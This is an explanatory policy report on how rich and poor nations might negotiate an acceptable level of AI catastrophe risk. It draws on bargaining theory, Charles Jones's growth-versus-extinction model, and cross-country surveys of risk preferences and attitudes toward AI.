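# How Nations With Different Development Stakes Could Agree on Acceptable AI Catastrophe Risk

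## Why countries may disagree about how much AI risk to accept

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The glossary in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) defines it in almost the same way. Under this definition, a system at the frontier this year will be an ordinary product before long. Many governments expect frontier systems to raise incomes and make up for shortages of doctors, teachers and engineers. Some also fear that one of these systems could do damage far outside the country that built it. Catastrophe risk is the probability of harm that threatens many countries or all of humanity. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four routes to such harm that recur in national policies: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure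 or nuclear command systems, help for terrorists who want a biological or chemical weapon, manipulation of whole populations, and an autonomous system that its operators cannot control. The last of these is the most disputed.

Countries differ in their development stakes, meaning how much they expect to gain from AI in income, health and independence. A government with much to gain might accept a risk that another would refuse, though the same systems would affect both. Almost nobody has studied whether such governments could agree on a common limit for AI risk, or on what terms, so much of the reasoning has to come from economics and older negotiations.

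### Two kinds of limit

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which development or release must stop or meet extra conditions. For example, a rule might prohibit any system with more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A capability threshold uses a measurable ability of an AI system as a stand-in for risk, and triggers extra conditions when a system has that ability. For example, a rule might apply once a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen.

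Governments find the capability version easier to use. A laboratory can test for a capability and report the result, whereas any figure like one in 10,000 rests on judgement because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Some regulators use an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI law uses about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, alongside capability and social impact. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations as an international reference point, with regular review as algorithms improve. Better algorithms need less computation to produce the same capability, so a fixed threshold would then miss dangerous systems.

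Capability thresholds and risk limits pose different problems for negotiators. Two governments can agree on a capability threshold while privately holding very different views of the danger. They can also agree to tolerate at most a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, then argue for years about which systems exceed that limit.

### Stakes, preferences and beliefs

Suppose that a new system has a 2 percent chance of destroying everything two countries have, and that each country values what it has at 100. The expected loss is 2 for each. The poorer country expects benefits worth 10 from the system and the richer one expects benefits worth 1. The poorer country wants the release and the richer one does not, although they agree about the odds and weigh them in the same way. Their stakes differ. (The numbers are invented, and a proper model of rich and poor countries has to ask what a life at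 each income is worth.)

Countries with equal stakes can still disagree because they have different preferences about risk and time. Risk aversion is how strongly a person or state prefers a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff. For example, a guaranteed 50 billion dollars has the same average payoff as a coin toss for 100 billion or nothing, but a finance minister who could not survive a bad year would take the guaranteed money, while another might toss the coin. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which future gains and losses count for less than present ones. A loss of 100 in thirty years counts as about 74 today at a rate of 1 percent and about 23 at a rate of 5 percent. A government with a higher discount rate will therefore accept more long-term danger in exchange for near-term benefits, such as clinics next year.

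Economists try to infer some of these preferences from what people pay for safety. If each of 100,000 people would pay $20 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $2 million to avoid one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

Countries may also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Two governments with the same stakes and the same caution will still disagree about how much AI risk to accept if one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and the other at one in 10,000. Politicians' views on this vary widely. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News, reports both President Trump's description of AI risk concerns as a "hoax" and leading researchers' warnings of potentially severe harm.

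Payments between countries can resolve disagreements that come from different stakes or preferences. Other countries can compensate one that gives up income, or pay a cautious country enough to make a gamble worthwhile. Nobody can compensate the dead, so payment for bearing a risk of extinction has to come beforehand. Within that limit, the two sides only need to agree on a price, because they already agree on the facts.

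Governments that disagree about the probability of a catastrophe will also disagree about fair compensation for the risk. Suppose a government wants its neighbour's consent to a release that could cause the neighbour a loss of 100. If the chance is one in 10,000, fair compensation is 0.01. If it is one in ten, fair compensation is 10. A payment in between might secure the neighbour's consent, but it would not settle which government is wrong about a risk to both populations. Evidence from joint testing or shared accident reports might. If it doesn't, the governments can agree to allow releases for now and to impose strict limits automatically if any system passes a named test, such as breaking into a power grid without human help. The confident government can sign readily because it expects the limits never to take effect, and the worried one gets protection in the case it fears. The trigger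 has to be a warning sign, such as a capability threshold, because after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to enforce the agreement.

The three sources of disagreement are hard to tell apart in negotiations. A minister who says the danger is exaggerated may believe it, or may say so because they want the economic growth from AI.

### A bargain between two countries

If the poorer of the two countries can release the system without its neighbour's consent, then release without conditions is the fallback, the outcome if they reach no agreement. It leaves the poorer country 8 better off (10 in benefits less 2 in expected loss) and the richer one 1 worse off.

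The richer country would pay up to 1 for no release at all, but the poorer country would want at least 8, so there is no deal. If a year of safety testing cut the risk from 2 percent to half a percent, and the delay reduced each country's benefits by a fifth, the poorer country would end up with 7.5, which is 0.5 below its fallback. The richer one would end up with 0.3, which is 1.3 above its fallback. Any payment from rich to poor between 0.5 and 1.3 would then leave both better off. Economists call such a transfer a side payment, meaning money, technology or another benefit given to a party so that it accepts an agreement. This range of payments is a zone of agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to its fallback.

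The size and direction of the payment depend on what happens without an agreement, and so on which country can act alone. If the richer country could veto the release, both would start from zero, and both would gain from a tested release without any payment.

Free-riding becomes a problem once a third country is involved. Testing makes that country safer whether or not it pays, so it has a reason to let its richer neighbour pay. If every rich country reasons this way, the payment never reaches 0.5 and the tests never happen. One traditional answer is the principle of differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but richer states, or those that caused more harm, must do more. For AI, the side payment would probably be benefit sharing, which means giving countries without frontier AI a share of its income, services, computing power or know-how.

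### How large are the development gains?

The argument that poorer countries have a lot at stake in AI relies on a few published numbers. Dunya News reported two of them on 30 September 2026. The World Bank said AI could compress a century of development into a decade, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that it could add about 4 percent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. Reuters reported both with a condition, and there are more conditions in the original sources.

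The century claim appears in the World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), where it depends on governments acting swiftly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. The argument is that training enough doctors, agronomists and officials can take generations, while AI adapted to local languages might give millions of people access to some of their knowledge much sooner. That is plausible for particular services. In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones produced nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months, at about five dollars per student.

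The claim would be far-fetched if it were about income. At 2 percent annual growth, income rises about sevenfold in a century, and achieving that in ten years would take growth of roughly 22 percent a year. In the most optimistic growth scenario the World Bank cites, AI raises potential growth in developing countries during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year. The bank's economists also concede that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, or improving services at scale, is hard to find.

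The 4 percent comes from *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by IMF staff writing in their own name, not the Fund's. For each sector, the paper multiplies three quantities: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of firms or workers that use it, and the cost saving per task. It then adds up the sectors, weighted by size, and allows for the extra investment that higher productivity attracts. Under current conditions, it estimates that AI would raise Sub-Saharan Africa's productivity by 0.2 percent and its output by 0.4 percent over the whole decade. Around half of the region's people lack reliable power, fewer than one in ten use AI, and about four-fifths of jobs have little exposure to it.

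Schindler and colleagues reach 4 percent by changing several assumptions at once. Adoption rises to around 40 percent, which adds 0.8 percentage points to productivity. Larger gains in farming add another 0.8, and the spread of AI into other sectors adds 0.3. This brings the total productivity gain to 2.1 percent, and investment roughly doubles the effect on output. They describe this as a scenario that depends on policy. The 4 percent figure is ten times what the same method gives for the region as it stands.

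Other estimates are much larger. WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025) covers a report commissioned by the African Development Bank, which estimates that AI could add one trillion dollars to Africa's GDP by 2035, nearly a third of the continent's present annual output. That projection also depends on data infrastructure, skills and regulation that do not yet exist. A government that believed this projection would think it had much more to gain from AI than one that believed the IMF staff.

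On current trends, the World Bank expects AI's productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. In its optimistic scenario, AI adds 2.4 percentage points to yearly growth in advanced economies and 0.8 in developing ones. Developing countries therefore have more at stake only if adoption speeds up a great deal, as in the high IMF scenario, or if a given percentage of income matters more to people who have little. The second view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about welfare rather than a forecast.

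Much of the gain may not depend on frontier AI. Many of the successes that the World Bank describes are small, cheap tools, such as crop diagnosis on a phone, weather forecasts for farmers, and software that assigns court cases to mediators. A threshold that applied only to the most capable systems would not affect most of these tools, so a developing country that accepted it would give up much less than the headline figures suggest. However, capabilities that first appear in frontier models later become cheap. The price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) with a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about 20 dollars in late 2022 to 7 cents in late 2024. A pause in frontier development could therefore delay the next round of cheap tools, though nobody has measured by how much.

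### Who builds the systems and who bears the risk

In the two-country example, the poorer country controlled the release, but very few developing countries could train a frontier system. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States or China, and the World Bank expects five American firms to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly output. Of some 3,600 AI start-ups in low- and middle-income countries, fewer than 1 percent work on advancing the technology itself. India, the United Arab Emirates and a few others have built their own models, mostly to serve local languages. The split between countries that can train frontier systems and those that can't does not follow income neatly, since the World Bank counts China as a developing country.

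Most developing countries therefore bear a risk that others create, and they may have less protection from it. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that systemic shocks will probably fall hardest on states with few resources to absorb them, and they cite a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4 percent of its yearly output. They reject the idea that safety and development conflict, and argue that Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA spread partly because people trusted its security. This is a good argument for safe hospitals and payment systems at home, but a weaker one for limiting frontier training, which may delay useful tools and is decided in California or Beijing.

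These governments decide whether to let the systems into their markets, what rules to apply there, and whether to consent to an international limit. Their diplomacy follows from that position. GCSP observes that India and many other countries of the Global South see AI governance mainly as a question of who gets access to frontier models and under what conditions. At the United Nations in September 2026, ministers asked to help write the rules.

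Countries without frontier AI companies have some means of pressure. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, mined 52 percent of the world's tantalum in 2025, a metal used in capacitors inside advanced chips. But a country that withholds minerals or market access also loses income or useful tools, and the frontier companies may carry on without it. It would then still face the risk while forgoing part of the benefit. Low-income countries have also done little to prepare. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by the middle of 2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

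## A model of growth against extinction, applied to a rich and a poor country

The bargain in the previous section assumed that each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which left open what a life is worth at different incomes. The Stanford economist Charles Jones had to specify that value for his model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which examines how long a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer each year but could also, in any year, kill everyone. Jones modeled a single society and did not apply the model to negotiations between states. But when a society should stop depends on its income, so the model also gives an estimate of how far a rich and a poor country would disagree about the same AI.

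### When to stop

Suppose that using the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g each year, and that each year of use brings a probability δ of ending the world. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To simplify the timing, Jones assumes that society chooses T at the start, that the growth and the risk both arrive immediately, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year.

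Let u(c) stand for the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. Society should choose T to make this expression as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they multiply the gains and the losses by the same amount.

An extra year of use adds gc to consumption. If u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption, that gain is worth gc × u′(c). The same year brings a chance δ of losing u(c), which is everything the person has. The extra year is worth having as long as δ × u(c) is smaller than gc × u′(c). Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) gives Jones's rule, which is to continue as long as

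δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. If AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption, Americans should use it only if the yearly extinction risk is below 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67 percent. As they get richer, v rises, because further purchases add less to an already comfortable life. They should stop using AI when v reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk.

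### Risk aversion and longer lives

How fast v rises with consumption depends on risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. In this case v is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the present American level. With a risk aversion above 1, utility has a ceiling and v rises faster. It equals 7c − 1 at a risk aversion of 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 at 3.

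Jones calculated the best choice for growth of 10 percent a year and a starting v of 6:

| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, society should continue until v reaches 10. With log utility, this requires ln c to rise by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is about two in three. With a risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57 percent.

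At a yearly risk of 2 percent, society should stop once v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but the gap between the resulting policies matters for diplomacy. If two governments had log utility and equal incomes, one that believed the risk was 1 percent would stop after 40 years, while one that believed it was 2 percent would never start.

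Jones also built a more detailed model, in which society either takes a single gamble by adopting AI or continues to grow at an ordinary 2 percent without it. The highest acceptable one-time risk is 35 percent at a risk aversion close to 1, falling to 4.9 percent at a risk aversion of 2 and 1.9 percent at 3. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption overnight would raise the last two figures only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because of the ceiling on utility.

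The acceptable risk rises much more if AI also lengthens lives. If AI halved the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent at a risk aversion of 2 and 26.5 percent at 3. For someone who only wants to stay alive, a reduction in the chance of dying from cancer offsets an equal increase in the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

These figures come from Jones's working paper of November 2023, which has the same tables as his September draft. He published the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In August 2025, in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he summarised its results as an acceptable risk of 33 percent with log utility and 2 percent or less at a risk aversion of 2 or 3. With halved death rates, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 3 was about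 25 percent. The pattern is the same in both versions, although the working paper's 4.9 percent is more than twice the later figure of 2 percent or less.

In one paragraph, Jones argues that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, while rich or very risk-averse people would be less willing. His reason is that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, as he explained more simply in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR).

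### One AI, two incomes

The example below puts numbers on that remark by applying Jones's formula, with log utility, to two invented countries. Jones gave no numbers for it, so the results are not his. Both countries would gain 10 percent a year from the same AI, and the same catastrophe would kill everyone in both.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person | $40,000 | $2,000 |
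| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 | 3 |
| Value of a year of life, in dollars | $240,000 | $6,000 |
| Highest yearly risk at which it would use AI | 1.67% | 3.33% |
| Years of use it would choose at 2% yearly risk | 0 | 20 |

The poor country's c is 1/20, and the natural logarithm of 1/20 is about −3, so its v is about 3. Both countries would want to use the AI if the yearly extinction risk were below 1.67 percent, and neither would if it were above 3.33 percent. Between those figures, only the poor country would want to use it. At 2 percent, it would continue for 20 years, until its v reached 5 and its people were consuming about $14,700 a year. The cumulative extinction risk over those years would be about one third for both countries.

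A twentyfold gap in income changes the acceptable risk by only a factor of two. Two equally rich governments would disagree just as much if one thought the AI was twice as dangerous as the other did.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much the rich country could pay the poor one to leave the AI off. One year of use is worth c × (g − δv) to each person. At a 2 percent risk, that is $2,000 × (0.10 − 0.06), or $80, in the poor country, and $40,000 × (0.10 − 0.12), or −$800, in the rich one. Because the growth is permanent, these amounts recur every year for as long as people survive. If the countries have equal populations and the poor one controls the AI, both would be better off if the rich country paid it anything between $80 and $800 per person each year to keep the AI off. If the rich country has a veto, the AI stays off without any payment, because the poor country would offer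 at most $80 per person for a year of use that costs the rich country $800 per person.

The range of payments both countries would accept narrows as the poor population grows relative to the rich one. With five poor people for every rich person, each rich person would have to pay at least $400. At ten to one, the minimum reaches $800 and the range disappears. At higher ratios, the poor country could in principle pay the rich one to accept the risk.

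A deal to give up the whole 20 years would involve much larger sums. The poor country's expected gain from those years is equivalent to a permanent 42 percent rise in consumption, or about $840 a head each year. The rich country would sacrifice nearly half its consumption, about $18,800 a head, to avoid them. It could therefore compensate the poor country only if there were fewer than about 22 poor people per rich person. But no parliament would readily approve payments close to the rich country's limit, and the poor country could take the money for several years and then switch on the AI anyway.

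### Dollars or welfare

If the two countries have equal populations, leaving the AI off gives the better total in dollars, because the rich country loses ten times as much as the poor one gains from using it. But using the AI gives the better total in welfare. With log utility, a dollar is worth 20 times as much to a person with a twentieth of the income, so the poor country's $80 counts for as much as $1,600 in the rich country. A planner who gave everyone's welfare equal weight would use the AI for about five years, at a total extinction risk of roughly 10 percent, as a compromise between the 20 years the poor country wants and the zero the rich country wants.

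The case for counting dollars is that it identifies deals both sides would sign. If the rich country actually pays, each side is better off by its own standards, and nobody has to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have, so in the example a year of life in the rich country counts for 40 times as much as one in the poor country. This sort of ratio caused a public quarrel among climate economists in 1995.

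The case for counting welfare is strongest when no payment will be made. A limit on AI would then cost the poor country $80 a head and give it nothing in return, even if the rich country could have afforded compensation. The objection is that the rich country has little reason to accept a planner's verdict that exposes its people to a risk they would refuse. The welfare calculation also isn't fully egalitarian, since it counts a year of rich life twice as much as a year of poor life, 6 against 3. A limit at this level of risk is therefore hard to defend to the poor country unless the rich one pays for it.

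### Sharing the benefits

The cutoffs so far are based on AI raising incomes equally fast in both countries. If only half the growth reached the poor country, its cutoff would be 5 ÷ 3, or 1.67 percent, the same as the rich country's. If only a third reached it, the cutoff would be 1.1 percent, and the poor country would be the more cautious one. The World Bank projects that advanced economies will gain two to three times as much from AI as developing ones, so both cases are plausible.

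A benefit-sharing programme that gave the poor country its full share of the growth would raise that country's cutoff from 1.67 percent back to 3.33 percent. Cheap access to frontier AI, offered without conditions, would therefore make poor countries more willing to accept the risk of building it. This would help a government or company that wants to go ahead, but it could turn poor countries into opponents of one that wants a limit.

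To secure restraint, the benefit has to end if the poor country goes ahead. A conditional benefit worth about $840 a person each year would match what the country expects to gain from 20 years of use. Unconditional aid would also make the country less willing to take risks, because richer people have more to lose, but the effect is weak. The aid would have to raise consumption from $2,000 to about $14,700 a person before the country refused a 2 percent risk. The conditional benefit could itself be AI, such as crop diagnosis or teaching software based on systems below the agreed limit.

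Health benefits could lead both countries to favour using the AI. If it lowered the yearly death rate by half a percentage point in each, then by Jones's reasoning a 2 percent extinction risk would count as a net risk of 1.5 percent, which even the rich country would accept. A poor country where many people die of treatable diseases might hope for a larger reduction, but it might get much of that from better clinics and older AI systems, without any extinction risk.

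### Ordinary growth

The simple model assumes that a society that leaves the AI off never grows again, but developing countries have potential growth of about 4 percent a year without AI. If the poor country grows at that rate anyway, AI adds only 6 percentage points, and the country's cutoff falls from 3.33 percent to 2 percent at most. For a rich country with ordinary growth of 2 percent, the cutoff falls from 1.67 percent to 1.33 percent at most. The disagreement at a 2 percent risk then nearly disappears. Poor countries that are already growing quickly have less reason to gamble than stagnant ones, which a simple division into rich and poor doesn't show.

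### The value of a poor person's life

The example used log utility because the other versions of the formula break down at low incomes. With a risk aversion of 2, v at a twentieth of American consumption is 7/20 − 1, or −0.65. Taken literally, this means that people in the poor country would be better off dead and should accept any risk. The value of life reaches zero at $2,500 a year with a risk aversion of 1.5, at about $5,700 with 2, and at about $11,100 with 3. These results are absurd, since people who live on less than $2,500 a year go to great lengths to stay alive.

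This result comes from the calibration. Jones adds a constant to utility so that v equals 6 at American incomes, but this doesn't guarantee sensible values at much lower incomes. One could instead calibrate the poor country separately. If its v is 3 at $2,000 and its risk aversion is 2, it still accepts a yearly risk of up to 3.33 percent, but at a yearly risk of 2 percent it stops after four years instead of 20, with a total risk of 8 percent. If its v is 6, like the rich country's, the two countries no longer disagree. The size of the disagreement therefore depends heavily on measured values of life in poor countries.

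*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) avoids negative values but has the opposite problem. It compares a world growing at 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over the main economic and political decisions and growth rises to as much as 40 percent. In the baseline, with AI growth of 30 percent, risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, a planner acting for all of humanity should accept a one-time extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. One sentence in the paper gives this figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table and discussion both give 0.28. With log utility and the same growth, the acceptable risk is 45 percent.

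Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence and do not add Jones's constant. Working backwards from their table gives present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 years, based on what Americans pay for safety. Using 6 and keeping their other baseline assumptions would raise the acceptable risk more than fiftyfold, to about 16 percent, although they describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameters. A utility curve of this family with a risk aversion of 1.5 can match American behaviour or give a positive value to a life on $2,000 a year, but not both.

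Their version can still be used to check the comparison between rich and poor countries, though they do not make that comparison themselves. With a twentieth of the consumption and otherwise the same assumptions, a country would accept a risk of about 1.3 percent, between four and five times their baseline figure. So poorer people still accept more risk in a model that values every life above subsistence, and the gap is wider than the factor of two in the log example.

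But beliefs about the danger vary far more than that. Growiec and Prettner list nine estimates of the probability that AI ends in human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from under 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to over 95 percent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). If the two countries shared an estimate, they would make the same choice under eight of the nine. Seven are far above 1.3 percent, so both countries would refuse, and at LeCun's figure both would accept. Only one estimate, 0.38 percent from a group of forecasters with strong track records, falls between the two cutoffs.

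### Future people and present leaders

Jones bases the value of life on what living people pay to protect themselves, so his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He concedes that many people find the chance of extinction much worse, and that this could justify stricter limits. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people can partly or fully offset the risk of their own death by having children, whereas nothing offsets the extinction of everyone. If so, a reduction in mortality from better medicine should not cancel out an equal risk of extinction, and the large acceptable risks in Jones's mortality results are too high.

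Counting future people can also favour taking more risk. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), assumes that successful AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable one-time risk ranges from 52 percent, if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people, to 8 percent, if each extra person counts for less than the last. Two governments with the same incomes and risk estimates could therefore disagree because one gives more weight to people who might never be born.

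The formula describes an average citizen, but the ministers who negotiate treaties may have different cutoffs. A minister in the poor country who consumes $40,000 a year has the same personal cutoff as an average American, 1.67 percent, while a poor American has a higher one. Ministers may also want fast growth to stay in power, whatever their own taste for risk. SIEPR quotes Jones's concern that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner extend this concern to political leaders, who may also feel that competition with other countries forces them to gamble. If a few such people make the decisions, humanity could act much less cautiously than its typical member would.

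### Spending to lower the risk

All these calculations take the risk as given, but in the paper behind his 2025 slides, Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much a country should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well the spending works. The best level of spending averaged about 8 percent of GDP a year, without counting future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was low or the spending achieved little.

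In the two-country example, someone in the poor country with 40 years to live would pay about $2,400 to avoid the same 1 percent risk, a fortieth of the roughly $96,000 the rich person would pay. Nearly all the money for safety would therefore have to come from the rich country. It has good reason to pay, because cutting the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1.6 percent would bring the risk below both countries' original cutoffs. Both would then want to use the AI, and nobody would have to pay for restraint. The cost of that reduction is unclear. In his baseline, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent, but he chose that number for illustration.

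## How far risk tolerance differs between nations

People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones, but there is little evidence that they or their governments would tolerate a higher chance of catastrophe. Researchers have studied how people in different countries choose between gambles, what they think of AI, and what they would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Several governments have also published limits on deadly industrial accidents. None of this measures the highest chance of a global disaster that a country would accept in return for a given gain, which is what a negotiator would most want to know.

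### Gambling with money

The broadest evidence on attitudes to risk comes from the Global Preference Survey. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2018) reports answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90 percent of the world's population. The polling firm Gallup interviewed them in 2012, mostly face to face, and typically sampled 1,000 people per country.

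To measure risk-taking, interviewers asked each respondent to choose five times between a sure payment and a draw with equal chances of a fixed prize or nothing. They raised the sure payment after a respondent chose the draw and lowered it after a respondent chose the payment. The five answers narrowed down the sure payment that a person valued as much as the draw. Respondents also rated their general willingness to take risks on an 11-point scale. Falk and colleagues gave the two measures roughly equal weight because that combination best predicted people's choices in earlier experiments.

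They measured patience in a similar way, with five choices between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months. These choices made up 71 percent of the patience score, and a self-rating made up the rest.

The team scaled all the sums to each country's median household income, so respondents in rich and poor countries gambled with similar shares of it. In the two-country example based on Jones's model, the governments had the same taste for risk but disagreed because their incomes differed. The survey tests whether tastes differ as well.

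The scores below are in standard deviations from the average person worldwide, and higher scores mean more risk-taking or more patience.

| Region | Risk-taking | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| South America | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 | 0.00 |
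| Western Europe | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East. But differences between countries account for only 9 percent of the variation in risk-taking among individuals, and 13.5 percent of the variation in patience. The rest is variation among people in the same country. If risk-tolerance scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from Sub-Saharan Africa would be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen Western European about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the regions did not differ.

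Careless or inconsistent answers make the variation within countries look larger than it is. Falk and colleagues calculate that, under very pessimistic assumptions about such errors, the true share of variation that lies between countries could be about three times the measured share. Most of the variation would still be within countries.

Average risk-taking has no clear relationship with national income. The United States, Canada and Australia score about the same as North Africa and the Middle East, while China, Japan and South Korea are risk-averse. Among equally patient countries, the more risk-tolerant ones tend to be poorer, but this pattern is no longer statistically significant after accounting for geography and climate. Africa's high score may partly reflect its young population, since willingness to take risks falls with age in rich and poor countries alike.

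Patience is much more closely related to income, and statistically accounts for about 40 percent of the differences in income between countries. The direction of cause is unclear. Patient people save more and stay in school longer, which could make a country richer. But someone who needs money for school fees this month has a good reason to take a smaller payment now over a larger one later, however much they care about the future. Either kind of impatience would favour releasing AI early, but governments choose their own discount rates, which need not match their citizens' patience.

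Later work by the same economists provides some evidence of a link between wealth and caution. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, by 190researchblog, summarises it as finding that average willingness to take risks is often lower in more developed countries, while richer people within a country are often more risk-tolerant than poorer ones. The second finding complicates the earlier point that a wealthy minister in a poor country would have as low a cutoff as an average American. If wealthy people also have a greater taste for risk, the minister's cutoff could be higher.

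These scores are hard to convert into a limit on AI risk. The acceptable risk in Jones's model depends heavily on risk aversion, but a country's position on his scale can't be worked out from a score in standard deviations. The survey's gamble also carried no risk of loss, since the worst result was winning nothing. The scores do predict some real behaviour, including smoking and self-employment. But unlike a smoker's choice to risk their own life, a government's decision to permit a dangerous AI puts everyone's lives at risk.

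Other measures of national character rank countries differently. The best-known is an index of "uncertainty avoidance" by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, based mainly on surveys of IBM employees. As expected, countries that score higher on this index tend to score lower on risk-taking in the Global Preference Survey, but the correlation (−0.38) is too weak for either measure to replace the other. African and South American countries look more willing to take risks in the Global Preference Survey than in Hofstede's index.

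### Hope and worry about AI

Opinion polls on AI show a clearer difference between rich and poor countries. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the university carried out with the accounting firm KPMG from November 2024. A companion release, Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, compares the two groups of countries:

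| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | three in five | two in five |
| Report benefits from AI | 82% | 65% |
| Report AI training | 50% | 32% |

Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, thinks that people in emerging economies trust AI more because it offers them greater relative benefits. That would mean the difference comes from what people expect to gain rather than from a greater willingness to take risks. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, a summary of a poll in 30 countries, supports this view. The countries where people were most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help their economy. Across all 30 countries, 52 percent of people were excited about products that use AI and 53 percent were nervous about them, so some people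 must have been both.

The Melbourne figures probably overstate enthusiasm in poorer countries. Both that study and the Ipsos polls rely mainly on people who answer questions online, who in poor countries are more educated and more urban than the general population. A sample in which most people already benefit from AI can't represent the farmers and informal traders whom development programmes are supposed to reach.

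The Pew Research Center interviews people in poorer countries mostly by phone or in person, which avoids much of this problem. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were mainly concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life and 16 percent were mainly excited. A median of 42 percent felt both equally, according to the news site IT-Online. People who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil. Brazil is much poorer than the other four, so national income can't fully explain how concerned people are.

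In a 2026 poll by the British firm Public First, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). AI development ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The countries included Nigeria, India, Indonesia and Vietnam as well as the United States, Germany and Japan. However, people who listed AI may have been thinking of jobs, fraud or children's schoolwork rather than catastrophe.

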